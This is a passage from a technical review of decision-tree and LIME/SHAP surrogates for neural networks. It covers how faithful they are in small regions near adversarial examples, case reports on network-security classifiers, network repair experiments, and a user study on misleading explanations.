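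A second network uses this description to classify the model's answer as correct, an ordinary error, an error caused by a corruption such as blur, or an error caused by an attack. On held-out images, it was right 88% of the time for CIFAR-10, 76% for CIFAR-100 and 73% for ImageNet. Ma and colleagues also measured how often the method ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. On CIFAR-10 it did so 93.9% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the best of four earlier methods.

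The test used new images but the same kinds of corruption and attack as in training, so the method might do worse against an unfamiliar attack. An attacker could also try to fool the model and the error predictor together, which is how Carlini and Wagner defeated ten earlier detectors. The predictor has five layers, so it provides no readable rule. Fitting a shallow tree to the same 300 directions would show how much accuracy a readable version loses. Gopinath and colleagues have also applied Prophecy's rules over neuron activations to a vision-language model.

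Other recent studies of perturbed inputs mostly compare types of perturbation. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, found that six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta were generally not robust to nine kinds of ordinary image edit, such as compression and brightness changes. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that rewriting a prompt without changing its meaning can substantially affect a language model's score and rank.

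*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that the stronger models handled superficial rewording well. But every model tested failed when given conflicting instructions and did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the problem.

A list of error rates by type of perturbation is in effect a one-level tree whose split the researchers chose in advance. It is easy to read, but it does not separate the inputs that fail under a given perturbation from those that don't. A natural next step would be to fit a small tree within each type, using features such as the length or subject of the question.

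These failures may have short descriptions. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that leading vision-language models share a small number of recurring failure modes, and that a simpler model can learn to predict the mode from the image and question alone. The errors were natural rather than adversarial, and GPT-5 assigned them to the modes. The predictor is also a vision-language model, so a developer would still need to test whether a few readable rules could make the same predictions.

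## Tests of whether fitted surrogates stay faithful on part of the input space

A fitted tree often comes with a single fidelity figure for all inputs, but a developer looking for adversarial examples needs the tree to match the network in one small part of the input space, where a high overall figure guarantees little. If a surrogate disagrees with the network on a share d of all inputs, and a region contains a share p of them, the surrogate could disagree on up to d/p of the region. With 98% overall fidelity (d = 0.02), fidelity is at least 90% in a region that contains 20% of the inputs, but it could be zero in a region that contains 2%.

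Random samples can easily miss such a region. The chance that n independent samples all miss a region of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reduce this chance to 5%, we need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

We need 149 samples for a 95% chance of hitting a region with a probability of 2% at least once, and about 3,000 for a region with a probability of 0.1%. A single point is too little evidence to judge a leaf, however, and a 95% chance of at least ten hits takes about 16/p samples, where p is the region's probability.

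In the earlier example of a flat boundary crossing an MNIST box, a surrogate fitted to a million random samples would almost certainly predict "correct" everywhere, and its measured fidelity on another million would be 100%.

### How LIME defines a neighbourhood

One way to improve fidelity in a small region is to fit a separate surrogate there. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). To explain a network f's prediction for an input x, LIME samples other inputs z and looks for the simple model g that minimises

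Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g).

Here f(z) is the network's probability for the class in question, z′ is a simplified description of z, and Ω(g) penalises complexity, such as the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. The weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

shrinks as the distance D(x, z) grows, so σ determines how large the neighbourhood is.

The explanation a local surrogate gives can depend heavily on the size of the neighbourhood it is fitted to. For example, a network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, with x₂ fixed at 0, has a slope of 1 at x₁ = 0.5. Suppose we fit a straight line to equally weighted samples of x₁, drawn evenly from an interval centred on 0.5. The best line has a slope of 1 if the interval extends 0.5 in each direction, 0.69 if it extends 1, and 0.37 if it extends 2. Each line is the best fit to its own samples, but the two wider intervals include inputs below zero, where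 the network's slope is −1.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) proposes letting the user vary the neighbourhood, and argues against seeking a single right level of locality. It also considers a surrogate's coverage (how much of the input space it describes) worth reporting alongside its fidelity and complexity. In the example, the slope drops as the interval widens, which would alert a user to the kink at zero.

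For images, LIME divides the picture into patches and creates samples by greying out some of them. These changes are usually far too large to fit in a small ε-box, so LIME can show which parts of a picture a prediction depends on, but not how the network responds to faint noise. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture, as adversarial noise usually does.

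They also warn that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is highly non-linear close to x. They suggest estimating the surrogate's fidelity on the samples and showing the user the result. This would expose a poor fit to the samples, but not errors where there are no samples.

### Measured fidelity near an input

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) found in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* that LIME's weights don't always make its surrogate local. For tabular data, LIME draws samples from the whole range of the dataset and relies on the weights π to favour the nearby ones. On a two-dimensional dataset of two half-moons, LIME produced boundaries with similar slopes for three widely separated points, although the classifier's boundary ran in a different direction near each.

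Laugel and colleagues drew points uniformly from a ball around x and compared the surrogate's predictions with the classifier's. For the three choices of x, LIME's surrogate matched the classifier less well in small balls than in large ones, whereas a local explanation should match it better close to x.

The proposed remedy is to sample around the decision boundary instead of around x. It searches larger and larger spheres around x until it finds a point in another class, then fits a linear surrogate to samples from a ball centred on that point. In tests on four public datasets, the balls had a radius of 5% of the greatest distance between x and any data point. The average score rose from 0.67 to 0.85 for credit-card defaults and from 0.64 to 0.79 for the popularity of news articles. Reducing σ in LIME brought these scores only to 0.70 and 0.67.

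The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how reliably the surrogate ranks points of one class above points of the other. A linear surrogate whose boundary has the right direction but lies too far from x can still get a perfect AUC, so these results don't show that the method locates the boundary accurately. The tests also used random forest classifiers rather than neural networks.

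More recently, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compared three kinds of surrogate within LIME on eight datasets, using a neural network with four hidden layers. It measured fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces on samples around an input. The table shows the results for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
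|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| California Housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames Housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The ordinary tree beat the linear surrogate on six of the eight datasets, but neither was reliably faithful. The neural decision tree was best on seven. It starts as an ordinary tree and replaces each yes-or-no test with a gradual transition. This makes it harder to read, because every leaf contributes to every prediction, so no single path gives the exact answer.

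Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also repeated each explanation with new random samples to see how much it changed. On California Housing, the linear surrogate's explanations had a similarity of 0.999 out of 1 across repeats, although its R² was only 0.30. A developer therefore can't judge fidelity by running LIME several times and checking that the explanations agree.

Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that fitting a LIME explanation involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

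### How the fitting data affect a tree

The choice of samples also matters for trees meant to describe a whole network. In the master's thesis *Novel Examination of Interpretable Surrogates and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning* (York University, Toronto), Chowdhury (2021) fitted trees of at most 55 nodes to neural networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The experiments covered six public datasets and four artificial ones.

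Chowdhury generated the fitting data in three ways. The first sampled from a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the training data, which gives points similar to real ones. The second sampled evenly from the full range of every feature, and the third took half its points from each of the first two. Chowdhury then tested every tree on the original test data and on new points generated in each of the three ways.

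Fidelity was highest when the fitting and test data came from the same source. Trees fitted to realistic points often did poorly on evenly spread ones, while fitting to evenly spread points could reduce fidelity on real data. Trees fitted to an equal mix of the two did well on both for many of the datasets, but not all. On the Iris dataset, for example, the tree fitted to the mix agreed with the network on 97.8% of the original test data.

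Larger trees were generally more faithful but harder to read, so a developer has to decide how much readability to give up. None of the test sets consisted of adversarial examples. Evenly spread points are a poor substitute because they cover the whole input space thinly, while adversarial examples lie close to real data.

Chowdhury also fitted small trees around individual points to find places where a network is vulnerable. For each point, Chowdhury used the network to label 100 new points in a ball around it, then fitted a tree to the labels with a standard algorithm. The tree had a single node when the point was away from the decision boundary and several when it was near, so a tree with several nodes flagged the point as potentially vulnerable.

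A single node is much weaker evidence here than in an exact tree, where it proves that the class is constant. If 100 random points all get the same label, we can be 95% confident only that other labels fill less than about 3% of the ball. Chowdhury illustrated the method in two dimensions, where 3% of a ball is a small area around or beside the point. In 784 dimensions, a boundary can pass very close to an image and still cut off far less than 3% of the ball's volume.

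### Explanations that change when the prediction does not

An explanation can be right for one image and wrong for another that looks the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) studied importance maps, which score each pixel by its influence on a prediction. The study used 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 without changing the predicted label. Even after random changes of this size, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000.

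Deliberate changes disrupted the maps much more. In one photograph of a truck, Ghorbani and colleagues shifted the map's focus to a cloud above it, while the network still recognised the truck. On CIFAR-10 images, the direction that changes the map fastest was usually nearly perpendicular to the direction that changes the prediction fastest. A network that resists ordinary attacks may therefore still have unstable explanations.

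The maps come from the network's gradients, and a gradient correctly describes how the network responds to tiny changes at the input where it is computed. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the methods for computing the maps are broken. In a ReLU network, a different gradient means the altered image is in another linear region. Their experiments didn't include fitted surrogates, but a linear surrogate fitted closely to one linear region would fail in the next for the same reason.

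Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, tested LIME, a fitted surrogate, on images with ordinary distortions such as blur, snow and compression. They distorted 70 ImageNet photographs and kept only the copies that left the network's top two classes unchanged. LIME's explanations could still change drastically, partly because the distortion changed how LIME divided the image into patches.

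Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez then replaced the distance D in LIME's weights with two measures of how different images look to people. The average squared difference between the explanations of the original and distorted images fell from 1,181 to 739 with one measure and 756 with the other. The standard deviations were almost as large as the averages, or larger. Smaller importance values could also explain part of the drop, because the squared difference doesn't adjust for their overall size. Most importantly, they did not measure fidelity, and greater consistency doesn't imply it, since an explanation that never changed would be perfectly consistent.

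Sampling also lets a dishonest developer hide a model's bias from LIME and from SHAP, another popular method, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Both methods generate artificial inputs that often look unlike real data, so the model can behave differently on them. A surrogate can therefore match a model closely on its own samples and be wrong about nearly every real case.

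In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, and got nearly identical results. They also multiplied the LIME and SHAP scores together, and the combined score was more robust than either method alone. But they tested it only on models designed to mislead one of the two methods, and they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. A model designed to mislead the combined score might well succeed.

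### Comparison with values from an exact tree

Researchers usually have no correct answer to check an importance score against, but the affine functions in an exact tree's leaves can supply one. Monke and colleagues used their RENTT trees to check LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, a method that fixes the inputs one at a time and records how the average prediction changes. They defined an input's exact contribution as its value times its weight in the leaf's affine function.

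On a network trained to compute |x|, the tree gave the expected weights of −1 and 1. SHAP and BreakDown agreed with the exact contributions apart from a constant offset. LIME's values formed plateaus or a smooth S-shaped curve, depending on its settings.

The differences were much larger on other datasets. Monke and colleagues divided the typical difference between two methods by the average size of their importance values. By this measure, the three methods differed from the exact contributions by 153% to 549% on regression tasks and by 1,696% to 10,379% on classification tasks. On the classification tasks, they differed from each other by 44% to 496%.

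These figures exaggerate how wrong the common methods are, because the methods measure different quantities. Suppose an input has a weight of 4, a value of 0.6 and an average of 0.5 in the data. Its exact contribution is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. SHAP measures the change from the average prediction, so for a linear model with independent inputs it gives 4 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.4. Both values are correct by their own definitions. Monke and colleagues deliberately left such differences in, arguing that the baseline is part of each explanation.

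In the classification results, the methods' values may also be on different scales. RENTT's values describe class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. If the other methods explained the probabilities, which can't exceed 1, that difference could account for much of the gap.

Rankings are less sensitive to scale. Monke and colleagues compared RENTT's ranking of the inputs with those from two methods that score importance over a whole dataset. The rankings agreed well on five of eight datasets, showed almost no agreement on two others, and tended to be opposed on the largest.

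Monke and colleagues also applied each method to the network and its RENTT tree, which should give the same values if the two models have identical outputs. BreakDown's results mostly differed by less than 5% on regression tasks, but by more than 200% on three of four classification datasets. They suggest that the cause may be the sharp boundaries between classes or very small average importance values. Another possible cause is that many of the artificial inputs these methods generate may have no branch in the tree, so the tree and the network are not equivalent for those inputs.

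Even an exactly calculated contribution describes only the linear region containing the input, so it can't reveal an error in a neighbouring region, such as the misclassified 9 in the MNIST case study.

### Improving and checking fidelity in a region

Sampling around the boundary has the best experimental support of the proposed remedies, and for geometric reasons it should probably help even more with images. If the boundary is flat, a ball centred on it has half its volume on each side in any number of dimensions. Five random samples from the ball then have a 97% chance of including at least one error.

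A good centre for the surrogate is hard to find. Laugel and colleagues search in random directions, which works poorly in high dimensions. With 784 pixels, a random direction that leads to a flat boundary typically reaches it at about 30 times the shortest distance, and the best of a thousand random directions at about nine times. A surrogate centred there would describe a part of the boundary far from the image. An attack that follows the gradient would find a much closer point, but Laugel and colleagues tested their method without such an attack and only on low-dimensional and tabular data.

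A related remedy is to add attacked inputs to the fitting data. Chowdhury's half-and-half trees show that mixing data sources can help, but the added points were random rather than attacked. The FailSAE error predictor learned from attacked images, but it is a neural network, so its results don't show that a small tree would do as well.

Adding attacked inputs also changes what the fidelity figure means. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the network on 99% of random points in a box and 60% of attacked ones. Its fidelity on an equal mixture is 79.5%, which describes neither group. A developer should report the two figures separately and test the surrogate on a different attack from the one used to generate the fitting data.

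Fidelity can also be reported by region. Laugel and colleagues coloured each test point in the half-moons dataset by LIME's fidelity around it, and fidelity was low where the local boundary differed from the overall trend. A developer can use such a report to see where not to trust the surrogate, though it doesn't improve the surrogate itself.

If a surrogate agrees with the network on all of n fresh random samples from a region, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on less than about 3/n of the region. A thousand samples therefore give a limit of about 0.3%. If we check 20 regions and want to be 95% confident about all of them at once, the limit for each rises to about 6/n. The developer must choose the regions before drawing the samples, or some regions will look good by chance.

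In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) start with an explanation and a required level of fidelity, then look for the largest box around the input in which the explanation meets that level with high probability. Like an ε-box, this box limits how much any one coordinate can change, so a developer could compare the two sizes directly. The method needs only query access to the model, and they tested it on artificial and real data.

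Like any guarantee based on random samples, this one still allows a very small region where the surrogate and the network disagree, which an attacker could find. Ruling out such a region requires a proof from a verifier.

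## Debugging and explanation in practice: case reports, repair experiments and user studies

A surrogate, even one with guaranteed fidelity, is worth building only if it helps someone find a fault, fix it or predict the next failure. In case reports from network security, small trees helped experts find faults. Repair experiments show what can happen when developers act on the faults they find, and a study with law students shows how an explanation can mislead its readers.

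### Small trees for network-security classifiers

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov et al., 2022) presents Trustee, a tool that fits a small decision tree to a trained classifier so that a security expert can check what the classifier relies on. Trustee draws a random share of the training data, labels it with the classifier's outputs and fits a tree to part of it. Where the tree and the classifier disagree on inputs in the other part, Trustee adds extra copies of those inputs to the data so that later trees give them more weight. After repeating this many times (50 is the suggested starting point), it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity.

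Such a tree can have hundreds of nodes, so Trustee keeps only the k branches that handle the most inputs. It runs the whole procedure several times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others. When Jacobs and colleagues left out this last step, a few of 50 trees agreed with the rest on only about 80% of inputs.

Trustee is poor at locating rare errors because its pruning first removes the branches that handle few inputs. It is better at exposing shortcuts, which are features that separate the classes in a particular dataset but have little to do with the task. The tree shows how the classifier makes most of its decisions, and the expert has to work out which inputs would make those decisions wrong.

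One published network used the first 784 bytes of each session to distinguish VPN traffic from other traffic almost perfectly. The decision tree that Trustee extracted from it checked only three bytes (43, 47 and 49) and matched the network on every test case. Jacobs and colleagues traced this to an extra header in the non-VPN recordings that about 90% of the VPN samples lacked, so the same byte position held different kinds of information in the two classes. Byte 49, for example, was usually a protocol number in the VPN samples and part of a machine's hardware address in the others, so the network could tell them apart without learning anything about VPNs.

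To check the tree, they changed those three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble non-VPN traffic. According to the tree, the network should then have misclassified all the VPN samples, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell only when they altered longer stretches, to 0.856 for bytes 32–63, 0.734 for bytes 0–63 and 0.398, little better than chance, for bytes 0–127.

### Describing a failure and explaining it

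The VPN tree matched the network's outputs perfectly but misidentified what caused them. To describe where a network fails, a surrogate only has to match its behaviour on the inputs it covers, but to explain why, it must also predict what happens when we change the suspected cause. The extra header shifted many bytes, so many different bytes could separate the classes, and the fitting algorithm could not determine which of them the network used. The tree still pointed the experts to the headers, and the larger alterations confirmed that diagnosis.

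An exact tree that covered the altered inputs would have correctly predicted the network's answers to them. But it wouldn't have shown why the network learned to use the headers, because that was a result of how the training data was recorded.

The other case reports also required expert investigation. A random forest trained on a popular synthetic dataset detected every example of Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak the contents of its memory. The full surrogate tree had 899 nodes, but in the pruned version a single test near the top, on the size of the server's largest packet, picked out all the Heartbleed samples. Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature and found that the total time between the server's packets worked almost as well, because the attacker in the dataset had never closed the connection. They then generated 1,000 new attacks that closed it after the server leaked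 data, and the forest missed them all. The first tree alone would not have predicted this failure, because the new attacks' packets were about as large as before and would presumably have passed its size test.

The case closest to an adversarial attack involved Kitsune, a group of neural networks that gives network traffic an anomaly score. A decision tree with three branches showed that the score depended mainly on the volume of packets. Jacobs and colleagues slowed the attack traffic in a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices, and the scores fell into the normal range. A real attacker could do the same.

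Finding a shortcut doesn't necessarily make it easy to remove. For another intrusion detector, which used 4,480 one-bit features, the tree pointed to a header field that reflected how the dataset's creators had set up their machines. The researchers removed that field and other prominent features, retraining each time, until only one field was left. The detector still achieved an F1 score of 0.990 on the same dataset. The original detector's average score on real traffic from a university campus was 0.282. Campus traffic differs from the dataset in many ways, so the low score shows that the detector was unreliable but doesn't confirm which shortcut was responsible.

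Jacobs and colleagues chose models they could reproduce, and caution that these do not represent the field. They also did the interpreting themselves, and call for user studies with network operators and security experts.

### Retraining on located errors

A developer who can describe an error region can produce more data from it and retrain the network. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on three networks that analyse images of people in cars. Two classify head direction, and the third locates points on the face.

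SEDE starts with real images on which the network fails and groups them by how the network's internal neurons contribute to the output. For each group, a genetic algorithm adjusts a simulator's parameters until it produces images that the network processes similarly. SEDE then searches for simulated images that make the network fail and for similar ones that don't. A rule-learning program uses the simulator's parameters, such as head angle and light direction, to separate the failures from the successes.

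SEDE produced rules for 26 of 31 groups. One of the groups without rules may have involved jewellery, which the simulator couldn't draw. To test the rules, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new images for each group. For one head-pose network, accuracy was 87.0% on random simulated images and between 6.2% and 79.8% on images that matched the rules. Across the three networks, accuracy was significantly lower on the matching images than on random ones for 25 of the 26 groups. This is firmer evidence than the scores for Singla and colleagues' failure trees, because they computed those scores on the same images they used to fit the trees.

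For retraining, they generated 50 images per group and combined them with the real training images and 5% of the original simulated ones. They compared the result with retraining on the same number of random simulated images and with HUDD, their earlier method. HUDD groups failures without producing rules and selects the random images closest to each group. The table shows accuracy on real test images.

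| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the face | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, more realistic simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

SEDE beat random data by 9 to 14 percentage points. Each figure for a retrained network is an average over ten repetitions. In each repetition, the researchers retrained three times and kept the network with the best test accuracy. Keeping the best of three probably inflates the gains over the original networks slightly, but the comparison with random data is fair because the researchers did this for every method.

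The contribution of the readable rules is less clear. The genetic algorithm had already found images that made the network fail, and retraining directly on those might have worked just as well. The accuracy figures also cover the whole test set, so they don't show whether the networks now work in the located regions. Generating another 500 images from each rule and running the retrained network on them would show whether they do. The failures were natural, and rules about head angles and lighting can't describe the faint noise in most adversarial examples.

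### Repairing individual neurons

Other repair methods look for the fault inside the network. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) records which neurons are active, and how strongly, on ordinary and adversarial inputs. It trains a second network to tell the two kinds of recording apart and uses it to identify influential neurons. The repair switches off neurons that are active only on adversarial inputs and moves the activations of others towards values typical of ordinary inputs, without changing any weights. It keeps a change only if accuracy under attack rises by more than accuracy on clean data falls.

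On MNIST, the repair raised accuracy under the attack used to design it by 20 to 83 percentage points, depending on the attack, and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points. On a ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, the gains were 17 to 60 points and the losses 1.9 to 3.5, but the repair took effect only after a separate detector flagged an input as adversarial. An attacker who evades the detector would face the unrepaired network, and Carlini and Wagner showed that earlier detectors were easy to evade.

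*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate Shapley values to rank layers, then neurons, by their contribution to the faulty behaviour. An evolutionary search then adjusts the weights of the highest-ranked neurons, balancing fault removal against lost accuracy. Against a one-step attack that tries to make the network output a chosen class, the repair cut the success rate by 95.0% on a CIFAR-10 network and 99.8% on a traffic-sign network. The initial rates were 80% and 70%, so this would leave about 4% and 0.1%. Accuracy fell by 0.66% and 0.37%.

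The choice of neurons mattered a great deal. When Sun and colleagues adjusted randomly chosen neurons in the CIFAR-10 network, the attack's success rate fell by only 0.48%. But their success rate counts only outputs in the attacker's target class. If the target is "airplane" and the repaired network classifies an altered cat image as "dog" instead, the repair counts as a success although the network is still wrong.

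Both methods locate parts of the network rather than regions of the input space, so a developer would learn which neurons to change but not which inputs had been at risk or how far each error extended.

### Whether a repair removes errors or moves them

Ben Hmida and colleagues tested each repair against attacks other than the one used to design it. The table shows some of the MNIST results. FGSM is a one-step attack that uses the network's gradient, and APGD-DLR is a stronger version with many steps. SPSA and Square don't need access to the gradient.

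| Attack used to design the repair | FGSM | APGD-DLR | SPSA | Square | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 5.9% | 40.6% | 4.1% | 38.4% | 97.7% |
| FGSM | 73.1% | 50.3% | 80.2% | 40.5% | 97.1% |
| SPSA | 71.2% | 25.2% | 87.5% | 27.6% | 95.9% |
| Square | 9.0% | 61.7% | 10.5% | 58.3% | 97.6% |

The repair designed for FGSM helped against every attack in the table. The repair designed for SPSA raised accuracy by 83 points under SPSA and also improved it greatly under FGSM, but it made the network more vulnerable to APGD-DLR and Square. A developer who tested this repair only against SPSA would have missed the added vulnerability.

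Even these tests may be too easy, because neither Ben Hmida and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues report running the attacks again on the repaired network. Sun and colleagues used separate images for repair and testing, but both sets came from the same attack on the original network. A repaired network can classify all the images from the original attack correctly and still misclassify inputs close to them.

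The classifier from the earlier sections, which returns class 1 when |x₁ − x₂| is at least 0.5, shows how a repair can move errors from one region to another. Suppose the correct class is 0 in the box within 0.1 of (0.2, 0.55) in each coordinate, and 1 in the same-sized box around (0.15, 0.8). The classifier errs on 3.1% of each box. To repair the first box, we raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. The largest difference between the inputs in that box is 0.55, so all its errors disappear, and a test of only this located region would find no problem. In the second box, the classifier now returns class 0 wherever the difference is below 0.6, so the error grows from 3.1% to 28.1%.

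A better test would run several strong attacks from scratch on the repaired network, including some not used in the repair. It would also list the inputs that the network classified correctly before the repair but misclassifies afterwards, because overall accuracy doesn't show how many there are. On 10,000 images, a loss of one percentage point could mean 100 new errors, or 600 new errors and 500 corrected ones.

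Exact trees could make this test complete for small networks. Subtracting the repaired network's tree from the original's gives every region where the class has changed. In the example, this is the region 0.5 ≤ |x₁ − x₂| < 0.6, which crosses both boxes. The developer would see that the repair changed more than the error it was meant to fix. None of the repair experiments described here included such a comparison.

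### How people respond to explanations

A faithful-looking explanation can also make people trust a bad model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied this with law students who had at least some familiarity with bail decisions. They first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or reoffend. The students were clearest that the model should not use race or gender, and they most wanted it to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

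The researchers then built a classifier that went against the students' wishes by using race and gender and ignoring the two facts they most wanted it to use. They fitted three rule sets to its outputs, each with fidelity above 97%. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier or one of the rule sets, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
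|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | used | not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | not used | not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | used | used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | not used | used | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are imprecise, but a difference as large as that between 9.1% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had also been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

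Higher fidelity wouldn't have solved the problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead even with perfect fidelity. In their example, two inputs are always equal in the data. The model returns 1 when x₂ ≥ 0 and the explanation returns 1 when x₁ ≥ 0, so they agree on every real case, but the explanation uses an input that the model ignores. The VPN tree had the same weakness, although nobody had designed it to mislead. Slack and colleagues' work on fooling LIME and SHAP relied on unrealistic inputs, whereas in Lakkaraju and Bastani's example the explanation can match the model on all realistic ones.

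Letting people ask questions may help. Six other students could request different explanations of the same model, such as one organised by race and gender, and only one of the six students trusted the model. Six people are too few to show how reliably this works.

Lakkaraju and Bastani measured trust in a readable set of rules whose fault was its use of race and gender. They didn't test whether readers could predict which inputs a neural network would get wrong. They cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) that comes somewhat closer to testing this, in which people found it harder to reproduce a model's outputs from longer explanations. That is a reason to prefer small trees, but someone who can reproduce a network's output still has to know the right answer to recognise an error.

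The most important gap in the evidence is whether engineers can use the error regions of exact trees to predict or repair failures. The experiments in the earlier sections measured the trees' size and plotted these regions, but did not test this use. The case reports and repair experiments above do not fill the gap, because they used fitted trees, simulator rules or lists of neurons.

A direct test would give engineers the same network and the same amount of time. One group would receive a list of adversarial examples, and another would also receive the regions that contain them. Both groups would predict which new inputs the network gets wrong and then try to repair it, and the researchers would run new attacks on each repaired network. A third group should receive plausible but incorrect regions. If its members were as confident as those given the correct regions, engineers' opinions of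 whether the regions helped would be very weak evidence.
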